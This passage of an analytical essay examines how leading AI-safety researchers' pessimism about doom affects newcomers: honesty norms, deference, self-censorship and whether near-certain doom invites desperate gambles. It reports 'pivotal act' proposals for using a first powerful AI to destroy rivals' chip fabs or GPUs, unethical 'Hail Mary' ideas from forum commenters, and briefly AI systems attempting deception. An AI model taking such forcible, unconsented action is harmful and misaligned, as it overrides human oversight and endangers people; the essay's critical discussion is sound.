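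Leahy and Gabe would call the praise a lie. On their definition, people lie whenever they hide their beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever their intentions. Immanuel Kant thought a lie required a declaration. He told his students that packing his luggage to make people think he was leaving on a journey would not be a lie. Most people today would probably say that the supervisor misled his student but didn't lie to her. The difference won't matter much to her, since she is relying on his answer to plan her career.

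Openly declining to answer is different, because it doesn't invite her to believe anything false. She may guess he is pessimistic, but she knows she is guessing, and she can ask somebody else.

Silence alone misleads people only if they would expect the person to speak up. If a researcher discusses the field's prospects at a career event without mentioning that he thinks it has almost no chance of success, the audience will reasonably assume he is more hopeful than he is. They won't infer anything if he leaves this out of a technical talk about neural networks. Leahy and Gabe's definition allows for this distinction because it depends on what listeners will predictably believe. But Leahy and Gabe went further and called for a norm of publicly stating one's true beliefs about grave matters.

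The replies to their essay show why outsiders find it hard to judge who is hiding something. One person said they had never concealed their view of AI's dangers and generally tried to answer questions honestly. They often said that slower development would be safer, but that coordinating it would be costly and politically difficult. Another put their P(doom) at roughly 35%, and thought responsible scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them and companies implemented them well. These policies commit a company to add safeguards, or to stop, as its AI systems become more dangerous. If the people Leahy and Gabe accused held views like these, they didn't believe AI progress should stop, so they weren't hiding that belief.

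Yudkowsky gave two reasons for volunteering his view. The first was that he had tried for some time to avoid panicking people, it hadn't worked, and no plans were left for panic to disrupt. A researcher with a P(doom) of 30% can't give that reason, because she thinks there are still plans to disrupt. She can give his second reason, though, which was that if humanity did survive, it would be partly because people had talked openly about the danger.

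The example of the ten imaginary researchers shows why someone has to do more than avoid lying. Each of the four silent pessimists could truthfully say that he had deceived nobody, yet the newcomer still hears 23%. Someone could fix this by polling all ten and publishing the results, so the pessimists needn't all write grim posts. The organizers of the February 2026 summit did roughly this, which let attendees contribute an estimate without defending it in public. However, the results covered only the people who agreed to publication.

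### Colleagues, students and the public

Yudkowsky's argument about trust applies most directly to colleagues. They have to coordinate with one another, they can question an estimate, and they usually know who disagrees with it. A student is less able to do these things, which is a reason to explain more to her rather than tell her less. A supervisor who keeps quiet about his doubts while she spends years on his project is like a seller who hides a defect, because he benefits from her work.

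The public has a different claim to honest estimates. Most people aren't choosing a career in AI safety and haven't asked for anyone's estimate, but their governments will decide what AI companies may build. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argued that most ordinary people and policymakers have never heard of the extinction risk. He thought AI policy groups worried too much about seeming respectable, as if their main problem were persuading people who already knew about the risk. In his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares accused much of the community of cowardice. MIRI had argued for candor more mildly in 2024, when it called honest communication "a good default" and reported that many non-specialists had reacted quite reasonably.

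This is an argument for making the estimate easy to find, but not for pressing it on everyone. Even Yudkowsky offered readers an alternative. At the end of the April post, he told an imagined reader who wanted someone else to settle the matter that many serious people thought there was plenty of time, and that such readers would be happier and more productive believing them. Bensinger counted the opening of that exchange as a joke, but a senior researcher could seriously offer newcomers a similar choice, much as a doctor might ask a patient how much she wants to know.

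### When the speaker may be overconfident

An honest estimate can still be wrong, and the people who hear it may adopt it on trust. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, raised this problem in a comment on the 2024 strategy update. He thought MIRI's staff should honestly report what they believed. But he also thought that if they were planning a large campaign to influence the world, they should consider whether they were overconfident, because their mistakes could discredit everyone else who wanted to pause AI development.

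Dai was also pessimistic, but he objected to MIRI being certain about how hard alignment is so long before anyone could know. He put the chance of doom from a failure of alignment at about 50%, and thought there was a further 50% chance of doom if alignment succeeded, for a total of about 75% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). He counted the loss of most of the future's value as doom, as well as extinction.

Another commenter replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if alignment turned out to be easier than it had claimed. Someone at MIRI agreed that it should face a penalty for bad predictions. This is a fair rule for a public argument, and it gives MIRI a reason to be careful. But it does little for a student who leaves the field in 2024 because of a prediction that turns out wrong in 2029, because she will have spent five years doing something else by the time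 MIRI loses credibility.

Her departure could also make the mistake harder to discover. A commenter called aysja guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried to develop an original approach to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions. Aysja pointed out that physicists in the late nineteenth century had spent decades looking for the ether, and that progress came quickly once Einstein dropped their assumptions. The commenter worried that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would deter people from trying something similar in alignment. If MIRI is wrong, newcomers with different ideas may be best placed to show it, and its pessimism might put them off.

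Deference also complicates the example of the ten researchers. Suppose that four of the five pessimists copied the fifth's estimate instead of working out their own. The newcomer then has six independent opinions, five at 10% and one at 90%, with a mean of 23%, the same mean she would get if the four had said nothing. When they repeat "90%" as though it were their own conclusion, they raise her estimate to 50% without giving her any new evidence. The same goes for optimists who copy an optimist. Someone who passes on a borrowed estimate should therefore say whose it is.

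MIRI's researchers don't seem to have simply copied Yudkowsky. In a survey Bensinger ran about a year before the April post, five of them estimated the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five replies are too few to establish what the whole staff thought, and colleagues influence one another even when their numbers differ. But a newcomer who assumed that everyone at MIRI considered survival almost impossible would have been wrong about at least three of them.

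Senior pessimists can make deference less likely without softening their estimates. In the April comments, Bensinger praised Yudkowsky's thinking about AI but called him "still some guy who can be wrong about things". He added that founders of a young field get things wrong more easily than authorities in a mature one, and that most people working full-time on alignment had a far lower P(doom). He also described how Soares's view had changed. In 2014 Soares reportedly gave humanity only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. A conference in Puerto Rico temporarily raised his estimate above 10%, because the participants seemed cooperative and well informed. He lowered it again when the political situation worsened and he decided some of those people understood less than he had thought. A student who knows this can check whether she would have changed her mind for the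 same reasons.

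## When pessimism is a verdict on other people's research

In an online chat with invited guests in September 2021, months before the April post, Yudkowsky harshly judged other people's research. The transcript appeared that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*.

### The 2021 transcript and an angry reply

The guests were anonymous by default because Yudkowsky wanted to learn what they actually thought. When one of them asked how he felt about the AI safety community and its recent growth, he answered, "Very grim." He thought almost everybody was "bouncing off the real hard problems at the center" and doing work that would predictably be useless once AI became superintelligent. In his view, people liked projects they knew would succeed and lead to a paper, which ruled out real research from the start. He also thought more money would only produce more low-quality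 work.

Yudkowsky made a few exceptions. He thought Paul Christiano's foundational ideas were "all wrong", but that Christiano was one of the few people trying to have any, and that with ten more like him something might go right. He expected Chris Olah to get too little done too late, but thought Olah's work might at least lead to something important. He also praised some results by Stuart Armstrong and by people who had worked at MIRI. The rest of the field looked to him like "a vast desert" of work that was "mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

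One guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky doubted that they disagreed about the value of small problems. He suspected that the guest expected AI to arrive later and alignment to be easier, which would leave decades for small results to add up. Yudkowsky's low opinion of the field's work therefore depended partly on his forecast, and a reader with a more hopeful forecast had less reason to share that opinion.

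In a preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky admitted that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. The researcher Andrew Critch had reminded him that people who think AI developers can't cooperate won't try to get them to. Yudkowsky therefore urged readers not to rule cooperation out. He gave no such warning about his remarks on research, although a student who thinks useful research is impossible won't attempt it either.

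Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, replied in a long comment he called a rant. He wrote that he could break the taboo on harshly criticizing MIRI and Yudkowsky only when he was annoyed enough. He objected to Yudkowsky's dismissal of other people's work and to how seriously readers took it, because he thought MIRI had itself chosen research that bore only indirectly on alignment. He accused some of the field's first and brightest thinkers of working on puzzles that fascinated them while calling everyone else fakers.

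Shimi also said he had to explain "again and again to stressed-out newcomers" that they could work on alignment without mastering model theory (a branch of mathematical logic) or decision theory (the study of rational choice). He tried to steer them towards problems where he saw progress. His testimony is useful because he dealt with newcomers himself, but he didn't say how many there were. He had also been reassuring them before the transcript came out, so "very grim" can't have caused their stress. MIRI's long-standing emphasis on mathematical theory is a likelier cause, if newcomers took it for an entry requirement.

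Bensinger welcomed the challenge but thought Shimi had made clearly false claims. Shimi had written of MIRI's "contempt" for experimental work. Bensinger answered that MIRI had a low opinion of most alignment research on machine learning, not of experiments themselves, and that it ran software experiments of its own. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky or MIRI already supported much of the research Shimi found promising. Yudkowsky had asked Bensinger to promote one of Shimi's examples, a post by John Wentworth, in MIRI's newsletter.

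Bensinger also defended calling the field unhealthy if one honestly thinks it is. He believed social pressure against such criticism helped make many scientific fields unhealthy, and he wanted people who disagreed with Yudkowsky to push back just as freely.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought Shimi was treating two questions as one. Shimi had argued that almost nobody outside MIRI considered it impossible to align AI systems built with roughly today's methods. Ngo replied that the disagreement was mainly about how hard the alignment problem is, and less about how good those methods are. He compared Yudkowsky to someone worried about ageing whose new allies all propose to cure cancer with radiotherapy. They might do it well, but ageing would still kill everyone. On Ngo's reading, competent research can fail to address the problem Yudkowsky has in mind, but a newcomer who sees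 the word "fake" is unlikely to take it that way.

Ngo persuaded Shimi to apologize. Shimi admitted that he had misunderstood the remark about fake work to mean that researchers were knowingly pretending. He now thought his real complaint was with readers who treated Yudkowsky's and MIRI's opinions as very strong evidence without looking at the arguments. He had found it easier to attack a famous person than "the invisible crowd" that deferred to him. He also regretted making it harder for MIRI and Yudkowsky to share their thinking, because they would have to fear more reactions like his.

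He was still concerned about newcomers. He still believed MIRI had influenced people who felt they shouldn't do the experimental work that suited them, or that they had to learn a lot of advanced mathematics first. He wrote that they often ended up not working on alignment at all. But he allowed that they might be right to question themselves.

A later commenter called the apology "an unhealthy obeisance" and accused Yudkowsky of using claims that others' work was fake, or far behind his own, to push people down, whether or not the claims were true. The commenter thought anger was a rational response, even if Shimi had expressed it imperfectly. It is hard to tell whether Shimi was deferring, because he had misread a remark, and an honest person would have corrected that mistake no matter who had made the remark. But a couple of people shared his frustration and told him so privately rather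 than in public.

### A list of disagreements that stayed private

In June 2022, two months after "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on LessWrong. It gave more than forty numbered reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One was that humanity has to align a dangerously powerful system on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky also criticized researchers, writing that the field was not being remotely productive on its lethal problems. He wrote that reading his list could not make someone a core alignment researcher, because that required the ability to write such a list unprompted.

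Christiano answered later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, but he disputed many of the arguments for near-certain doom. In the comments, he put his own probability of losing control to AI in this way at about 20%. (The 46% attributed to him in lists of P(doom) is a later figure that also covers other ways of ruining the future.) One reader, who had guessed anything from 30% to 90%, felt "much better on an emotional level" after seeing the 20% figure. The reader also knew several people who had been pretty down after Yudkowsky's recent posts.

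A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment then said that he had privately listed his disagreements with Yudkowsky's post when it came out. Eleven of his points matched Christiano's. Both men thought, for example, that AI systems might attempt deception before they were good at it, which would give researchers a chance to learn. Both also thought that Yudkowsky confused "this approach doesn't obviously work" with "this approach is doomed".

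The student added three objections that Christiano hadn't made. One, which also went against Christiano, was that companies might have to solve some alignment problems early, since nobody can sell a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. He also rejected Yudkowsky's view that people are unlikely to make progress on alignment unless they discovered the problem for themselves. He knew of no other field where this was true, and pointed out that nobody demands it of people working on climate change.

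If the student had kept his list to himself, readers would have missed three new objections. They would also have missed some evidence for the eleven shared ones, because he had reached them before he read Christiano's post.

Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people had feared how others would receive their disagreement until Christiano went first. He thought the same thing had happened on his own side, where the tone of discussion changed quickly after he became the first to say openly that everybody was dead. He wrote that people who disagreed with him should talk, especially if they thought they had solutions.

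The student answered with six reasons in order of importance, trying to be honest rather than flattering to himself. The first was that turning his private notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work, which he didn't think was worth it. The second was his reputation. He was unknown in the field and about to start a career in it, and he feared that readers would dismiss his opinions as "the ramblings of a self-impressed newcomer". He had also expected, correctly, that somebody more established would write a better reply.

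His next reason was a general anxiety that his ideas might be dumb or that nobody would take them seriously. He also mentioned anger, since he considered Yudkowsky's list unhelpful or worse, and he worried that a reply would sound angrier than he wanted and damage his reputation further. The last reason, perhaps 1% of his hesitation, was that he was going to teach a course on decision theory at Harvard and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture. He didn't want Yudkowsky to know him first as an unpleasant person who had written an angry list.

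Yudkowsky's manner plays a clear part only in the anger and, slightly, in the hoped-for lecture. In every field, the effort involved keeps people from publishing. Leaving the reply to someone more established makes sense for one person, but if everyone does it, nobody replies. The student feared for his reputation among readers in general, and he conceded that they had some reason to be wary, because LessWrong did publish a fair number of posts by people with a shallow understanding of alignment. His case is good evidence that newcomers fear looking foolish, but weaker evidence that they fear Yudkowsky.

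A commenter called concernedcitizen64 blamed Yudkowsky more directly. The commenter argued that when a respected leader writes a long, angry post to show that other people can't do original work, those people stop proposing plans because they don't want to add "noise" or look stupid. The commenter expected most readers, apart from established figures like Christiano, to conclude that they "should just shut up", even if they believed they had a solution.

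Yudkowsky suspected that the student had been expecting pushback from other people too. Another commenter replied that this happened when a community leader normalized condescension towards people who ask questions, because others learned from his example. The commenter said that thinking about Yudkowsky's worldview had harmed their mental health, and that they would never post their questions and criticisms on LessWrong. No one else in the thread described self-censorship so plainly or named its cause, although this commenter did still post a complaint.

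One longtime lurker guessed that the usual reasons for not publishing mattered more than fear of disagreeing with high-status people, and thought LessWrong was good at showing that it valued high-quality criticism. But the lurker agreed that a leader's claims about the quality of the field could change how useful people expected their own ideas to be. Another commenter had mostly stopped posting half-finished ideas because readers had ignored the earlier ones.

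### Treating the verdict as a claim to check

A well-known contributor agreed with concernedcitizen64 about the effect but suggested a way to resist it. When the contributor noticed themselves worrying about status, they tried to think of Yudkowsky as just a source of statements, some of them interesting and even true: "If Eliezer says everyone's ideas are awful, that's another claim to be evaluated." The contributor treated the claim that everyone was doomed the same way, and thought that anyone who turned out to be wrong on a technical point could change their mind and keep working.

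Someone objected that people do care about status, so advice that assumes they don't is no use to them. The contributor accepted that the habit wouldn't fix the forum's bad incentives, which they blamed partly on Yudkowsky's condescension and rudeness, and said it only helped them think for themselves. The habit is probably easier for someone whose reputation is secure than for a student whose future employers are reading.

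A student can follow the advice only if there is something to check. She can test a claim that a particular method fails under particular conditions, but "mostly fake or pointless or predictable" is much harder to test. One reader of the 2021 chat couldn't work out what "predictable" meant or why it made research useless, since new ideas that Yudkowsky liked seemed no less predictable than those he dismissed. Another reader gave an example specific enough for a student to argue with. This reader had been confident that people in a set of experiments would mostly fail to coordinate on problems that had no obvious way to divide up. That is apparently what happened, so the reader learned almost nothing from the experiments, but still thought they had been worth running in case of a surprise.

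Even experienced researchers had trouble finding the reasons behind Yudkowsky's confidence. In a separate discussion, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah said he had looked for the argument that made doom nearly certain and not just plausible, and didn't see it. He suspected that Yudkowsky's confidence rested on intuitions about intelligence that he didn't share. One commenter defended such intuitions, saying that an expert can be right before he can explain why, although outsiders needn't take his word for it. Ngo was less convinced, partly because Yudkowsky had seemed confused when Ngo pressed him for predictions made in advance. A first-year student has little chance of checking an argument that Shah couldn't find, so she has to decide how far to trust Yudkowsky instead.

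### From a low estimate to an unposted idea

These threads suggest how one person's pessimism can stop another from sharing an idea. A senior researcher says the field is very unlikely to succeed, partly because current research avoids the real problem. Because of his standing, a newcomer believes him without checking. She reasons that if experienced people are wasting their time, she probably is too, and decides that writing up her idea isn't worth the work or the embarrassment.

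Suppose a junior researcher starts out thinking that 40% of the field's ideas are useful, and that she is four times as likely to get excited about a useful idea as about a useless one. When an idea excites her, the odds that it is useful are 4 × 40/60, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. If she adopts a leader's view that only 5% of ideas are useful, the odds fall to 4 × 5/95, and the probability to 17%. She may also conclude that she is bad at telling good ideas from bad ones, and that she is only one and a half times as likely to get excited about a useful idea. The probability then falls to 7%, even though the idea itself is the same.

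Whether she should still post it depends on how much work that takes. If a useful idea saves other researchers 100 hours and a useless one wastes two hours of their reading time, posting at 7% gains the field about five hours on average. If she can write the idea up in ten minutes, she should, and only fear for her reputation would stop her. If a proper post takes her 20 hours, she would be right to skip it at 7% or 17%, but wrong at 73%. A harsh verdict on the field can therefore keep even someone who fears nobody from posting, because the effort looks wasted. The graduate student put effort first, but this doesn't seem to be what stopped him, since he rejected Yudkowsky's verdict.

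As the example of the ten researchers showed, newcomers misjudge opinion in the field when some people keep quiet, and a newcomer who thinks she is in a small minority may then keep quiet too. One commenter claimed that people who disagreed with Yudkowsky had to meet a much higher standard to get a hearing on LessWrong than people who agreed with him. Nobody measured this, but a hypothetical example shows the possible effect. If ten readers agree with a famous writer and ten disagree, and 60% of the supporters post but only 30% of the critics do, a newcomer sees six supporters and three critics. If that apparent majority then discourages half of those critics from posting, she sees a ratio of four to one in the next discussion.

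### Would a polite verdict do the same damage?

A low estimate of someone's chances isn't enough to produce this effect. Yudkowsky expected Olah to fail but still called him exceptional, and a student doing similar work might have found that encouraging. The critic's standing matters a great deal, since most people would ignore the same verdict from a stranger. Standing also protects the person being criticized. Christiano had read that his foundational ideas were all wrong, and he still published a long list of disagreements under his own name. Senior researchers can't stop being well known, but they can change the content or tone of their dismissals.

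One reader of Christiano's post wrote that the problem with Yudkowsky's recent posts was their insults, not their pessimism, and that an editor should have cut the insults. Shimi's experience also suggests that tone matters. In the 2021 thread, Bensinger and another participant, Ben Pace, pressed him to explain how the work he favoured would lead to success, which is close to the doubt Yudkowsky had expressed. Shimi found their approach far less off-putting, and said it had made him think about the route to success instead of only asking whether the work was making progress. However, he was an established researcher and had already vented his frustration.

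Experimental evidence from medicine suggests that contempt can do harm by itself. For *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (2015), Riskin, Erez, Foulk and colleagues had 24 teams from neonatal intensive care units in Israel treat a simulated premature baby whose condition was getting worse. They randomly assigned each team to hear either neutral comments from a visiting expert or mildly rude ones unrelated to the team's performance. Judges who didn't know which comments a team had heard scored recordings of the sessions. The teams that heard rude comments averaged 2.6 for diagnosis and 2.8 for carrying out procedures, compared with 3.2 and 3.3 for the other teams. They also shared less information and asked for less help, which accounted for much of the difference.

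The rude comments contained nothing about the teams' own work, so the content of a verdict can't explain the result. But the teams were doctors and nurses working under pressure on a single day, while a student may take months to decide whether to post an idea. The experiment also didn't test polite criticism, so it can't show that polite criticism is harmless.

A senior scientist's standing may discourage others even without rudeness. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active, and compared them with similar fields whose leading scientists were alive. After a death, researchers who had never worked with the dead scientist published around 8% more in the field, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his colleagues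 concluded that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive. These outsiders weren't all young. The study also doesn't show why each of them had published less before the death, and some may have thought there was little left to add.

A polite verdict would probably make newcomers less afraid to reply, but it would do less to stop them deferring. A student who politely learns that 95% of the field's work is useless still ends up at 17% in the example above. One who enjoys experiments may still decide that she has to learn mathematical logic first. She might even find a polite verdict harder to dismiss, since she can't blame it on bad temper. Bluntness made Yudkowsky more credible to at least one commenter, who would have gone to him first for an opinion on their plans because he obviously wasn't trying to look professional or impressive.

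Changing a newcomer's mind about a research approach does no damage if the verdict is right. Vaniver, who defended Yudkowsky in the 2021 thread, compared some alignment research to building a bridge to the moon. Stronger metals would let the builders go higher, but the project would still fail because the moon moves relative to the earth. A student who learns early that their approach has this kind of flaw can save years of work.

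A student who hears such a verdict on her research also needs something else to try. In the 2021 chat, a guest asked Yudkowsky for more direction on where to focus, and he replied that he wasn't sure what to try in alignment research himself. A student left without an alternative can look for a new approach or leave the field, and she is less likely to look if the verdict has also convinced her that she has no talent for the work.

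## Whether near-certain doom encourages desperate gambles

A newcomer who decides that ordinary research can't succeed may start looking for something more drastic. She will judge whether a drastic plan is reasonable largely by how likely she thinks survival is without it.

### When a gamble looks worth taking

Suppose humanity has a chance *p* of surviving if people carry on as they are, and a chance *s* if they try a drastic scheme. Someone who cares only about survival will favour the scheme whenever *s* is greater than *p*. Very few schemes meet that condition if *p* is 50%, but if *p* is 1%, a scheme with a 5% chance does, even though it would fail 19 times out of 20. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's "0%" means that such a person would favour any scheme with some chance of success.

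Suppose a student takes the 1% estimate from an authority. If he is right, the scheme raises humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 5%, a gain of 4 percentage points. If he is wrong and the true figure is 20%, the scheme lowers it to 5%, a loss of 15 points. If those are the only two possibilities, she needs to be at least 79% sure that he is right before the scheme is worth trying. The median answer in the February 2026 poll of summit attendees implied a 75% chance of survival, and if that figure is correct, the scheme would lower it by 70 points.

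She may also have overrated the scheme, as people often do with their own ideas. If its real chance of success is 0.5%, she halves humanity's chance of survival even if the authority is right. If the true baseline is 20%, she cuts it to a fortieth. A low estimate of *p* also makes this mistake easier. Someone who puts *p* at 20% would have to overrate a 0.5% scheme more than fortyfold to prefer it, but for someone who puts *p* at 1%, anything more than twofold is enough.

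The danger grows with the number of people considering a desperate gamble, because one of them is enough to do the damage. If twenty people independently consider the same scheme, and each has a 5% chance of overrating it badly enough to act, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

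Comparing *s* with *p* also leaves out the people the scheme would hurt, and being nearly certain of doom weakens some of the usual deterrents. Someone who is 99% sure that everyone will be dead in ten years expects to serve only about ten years of a thirty-year prison sentence.

A milder version of this reasoning can be sensible. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* urges readers to plan around the few draws that could still win, but also to play carefully. Unlike a card player, who can see roughly how far behind he is, a researcher can't see how far behind humanity is. And while the player risks only a game he was already losing, a researcher's failed scheme could take away a chance of survival that she didn't know other people had.

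### The "Hail Mary" proposals

A commenter on the April 2022 post asked about "Hail Mary" strategies, desperate long shots that people had previously discarded as too risky, and added, "A cornered rat should always fight." Yudkowsky guessed, with some sarcasm, that these strategies had significant downsides if they failed. He was much more cheerful about long shots that wouldn't ruin the futures where there was still hope. The commenter admitted that most of the discarded strategies would do damage, but had some hope for widespread propaganda to get people to coordinate.

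One defender of desperate strategies argued that people should break ordinary moral rules if doing so adds even one chance in 100,000 of success. When someone asked whether this wasn't obviously a less dignified way to die, the defender replied that outcomes matter, not how hard we try. Pressed on how likely such strategies were to work, the defender conceded that the odds were low and admitted to not being good at judging probabilities below 1%. The defender then suggested pairing up alignment researchers so that one controlled an electrode in the other's pleasure centres, and giving both free access to methamphetamine and LSD, a plan that would have harmed those researchers first.

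Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was really to do something unethical and then almost certainly have everybody die anyway. He advised anyone considering such a plan to "exhale, step back" and not damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for the first sign of a miracle. He thought people who assume that giving up their ethics must achieve something only hurt the possible worlds in which humanity might have survived.

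Other suggestions ranged from harmless to appalling. One commenter proposed running for office in a small district and working upwards. Another could imagine a world war being a great thing, because the two sides would destroy each other's data centres and chip factories. Someone replied that this would only delay AI briefly. The commenters gave no sign of preparing to carry out these ideas, but their comments show that a few readers responded to the post by thinking about gambles.

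Yudkowsky anticipated this in the post, where he imagined a reader who wants to act as though a clever scheme will work because everyone is dead if it doesn't. He replied that people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they assume that away too, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. If a scheme depends on four independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, it has a 0.16% chance of working. He thought an expected-utility argument could justify at most one such assumption in a lifetime.

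He also thought that people should discount their estimates of *s* steeply, because alignment is new and hard to test, and plans will run into problems nobody foresaw. He guessed that a scheme he felt certain would work in theory might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seemed 40% likely to work would have none. These figures are a rule of thumb, since he had no record of similar schemes to calculate them from.

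His most important argument was that desperate schemes damage the efforts that might succeed, so even someone who puts *p* at 1% has something to lose. Suppose the 1% chance of survival is the product of a 10% chance that an unexpected opening appears and a 10% chance that the field can then use it. A scandal that halves the field's ability to use the opening also halves the chance of survival, to 0.5%. If the scheme that caused the scandal had a 0.3% chance of working, the total is about 0.8%, which is lower than the 1% without the scheme.

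The same calculation undermines the claim that one chance in 100,000 is worth pursuing no matter how immoral the means. With humanity's chances otherwise at 1%, the scheme does more harm than good if it reduces them by more than a thousandth of that 1%. Nobody can estimate side effects that precisely. As someone in the thread pointed out, people judging such tiny changes often don't know whether they are making things better or worse.

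One commenter suspected that some of this talk about side effects was an excuse. The commenter argued that people who claim to judge actions only by their results may be uncomfortable breaking moral rules, and may stop looking for further effects once they have found enough to justify obeying the rules. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have proved that every drastic scheme must fail. But the same bias can also favor drastic schemes, since someone who is frightened and fond of her own plan has a strong motive to stop looking for further effects once the plan seems to work.

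### Can a warning undo the incentive?

A reader who believes everything Yudkowsky wrote has no reason to gamble. She accepts that *p* is tiny, but she also accepts that a scheme she rates at 5% has no real chance, so it fails the test. The risk arises if she adopts his estimate of *p* but keeps her own estimate of *s*. That is easy to do, because she can quickly accept his claim about the world, but to follow his warning she has to distrust her own judgment about an idea she likes. The "Hail Mary" commenter was replying to the post that contained the warning, and another person in the thread asked whether a defender of rule-breaking had read it.

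Yudkowsky also left an exception. He described himself as relatively safe to be around because he wouldn't do anything extreme and unethical "unless it would really actually save the world", and he was sure that no such action existed. A reader convinced she has found one could take the sentence as permission. She couldn't read a flat rule against violence and fraud that way, because it applies whatever she thinks the odds are.

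Yudkowsky came closer to a flat rule in his advice to people who reason badly about consequences. He imagined asking someone to rob a bank and give the money to the poor. Some people will immediately think of the risk of getting caught, the cost of insuring banks, and what society would be like if everyone robbed for a good cause. Others count only the money that reaches the poor. He told the second group to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. But people who overlook side effects don't notice that they do, so they may not realize the advice is meant for them.

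He seems to have known that warnings have limits. When his imagined reader said that some of his self-proclaimed fans didn't seem safe to be around, he answered that he had failed to teach them what he knew and, in hindsight, would have warned them not to try. He still preferred to speak openly, for the same reasons he gave against keeping quiet to avoid panic.

The warning did reach some people. One LessWrong user summarized the post as advice to raise the log odds of survival without doing "anything stupid and rash", and another user endorsed that summary. The first user added that if an action is far from normal behaviour and looks bad to a lot of people, it probably is bad.

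Extreme pessimism can also weaken the temptation to take desperate gambles. Someone who thinks that nothing will work has no reason to risk prison for a scheme, and is probably more likely to do nothing. The risk comes from people who are pessimistic about everyone's plans except their own.

### What newcomers learn from talk of pivotal acts

Some senior people in AI safety have discussed drastic plans of their own. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference site where Yudkowsky explained ideas about alignment, defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition doesn't require force, but the debate has mostly been about a single group building powerful AI safely and then using it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

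Andrew Critch criticized this idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), less than three weeks after the "Death With Dignity" post. He had heard dozens of people argue for it. They reasoned that artificial general intelligence could kill everyone unless its developers align it very carefully. If the first group to build it succeeds but lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe system. They concluded that the first group should use its AI to destroy the others' hardware.

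Critch largely accepted the premises but thought the conclusion didn't follow, because a company doesn't have to do everything itself. Long before it could shut down its rivals, it would probably have surprising new capabilities that it could demonstrate to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

Critch was concerned partly about how people talked. At events, he had repeatedly met people who said that an AI company should "just melt all the chip fabs" (the factories that make computer chips) as soon as it could. When he pressed them, some said that of course they didn't mean it. But at least a dozen people were serious about such arguments, and told him that using force was the only morally right thing to do. A newcomer who is too shy to press a senior person can't tell whether that person is serious. She may conclude that experienced people privately favour sabotage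 and that objecting would make her look naive. Critch didn't think that most people in the community held this view, and he wrote partly to discourage the ambiguous jokes.

He also described what happens to an organization that plans for such an act. It has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. These people will struggle to cooperate with outsiders and start to distrust colleagues whose opinions sound too conventional. If they ever control a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before a rival can stop them. In a June 2022 follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that the head of a company would have to wonder whether such employees might one day turn an AI against the company for the sake of their own idea of the greater good. A young researcher who picks up this attitude from her mentors may therefore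 become a worse colleague, even if she never does anything drastic.

Pessimism contributes to the appeal of pivotal acts. One commenter told Critch that their supporters were much more pessimistic than he was about convincing global institutions to act, rather than making a logical mistake. The commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is "not a plan." In a later discussion, another participant made a point that amounts to the same comparison of *s* with *p*, saying that someone with a very high P(doom) may favour acts that make outcomes more variable, while someone only a few bits more optimistic may be much less keen.

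But the argument Critch heard doesn't require near-certain doom. Someone who puts humanity's chance of survival at 50% could accept it if she thought one trustworthy company, acting alone, would raise the chance to 60%. She would need great confidence in that company and very little in governments. If senior researchers want newcomers to be wary of pivotal acts, explaining how regulation could work may help more than softening their estimates of doom.

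Critch proposed that many companies and states should bring about the necessary change together, each carrying out part of it in its own territory. His example was a network of devices that would shut down any computer equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the network and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. In "AGI Ruin", he had given burning all GPUs (the chips used to train AI) as an example of an act powerful enough to matter, and he now said he had put it that way to be frank about how scary such acts are. Critch had thought the passage could certainly be read as recommending that AI developers plan to do this, but he hadn't been sure it was meant that way, and a beginner would probably have been no better able to tell.

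One defender of pivotal acts feared that Critch's criticism would create a stigma. The defender thought most of humanity's hope lay in someone carrying out such an act, and objected to treating many of the available strategies as villainous and unfit for discussion. Critch's position still allows that discussion. He wanted humanity to develop ways to shut down out-of-control AI in an emergency, but objected to AI companies doing the planning. Senior researchers can discuss the subject with students and draw the same distinction.

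Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. She told Shapira in the interview *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* that MIRI's old hope of building an AI and then carrying out a pivotal act would have been a "coup", and complained that Yudkowsky had never reflected on whether it was acceptable. Shapira thought Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer. Elmore's objection is about consent, so it would apply even if the gamble had excellent odds.

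### Has anyone acted on such reasoning?

There seems to be no well-documented case of a junior researcher who committed a crime, violent or otherwise, and cited a senior researcher's pessimism as the reason. People have quit jobs and changed their life plans, but those decisions don't put other people's lives at risk.

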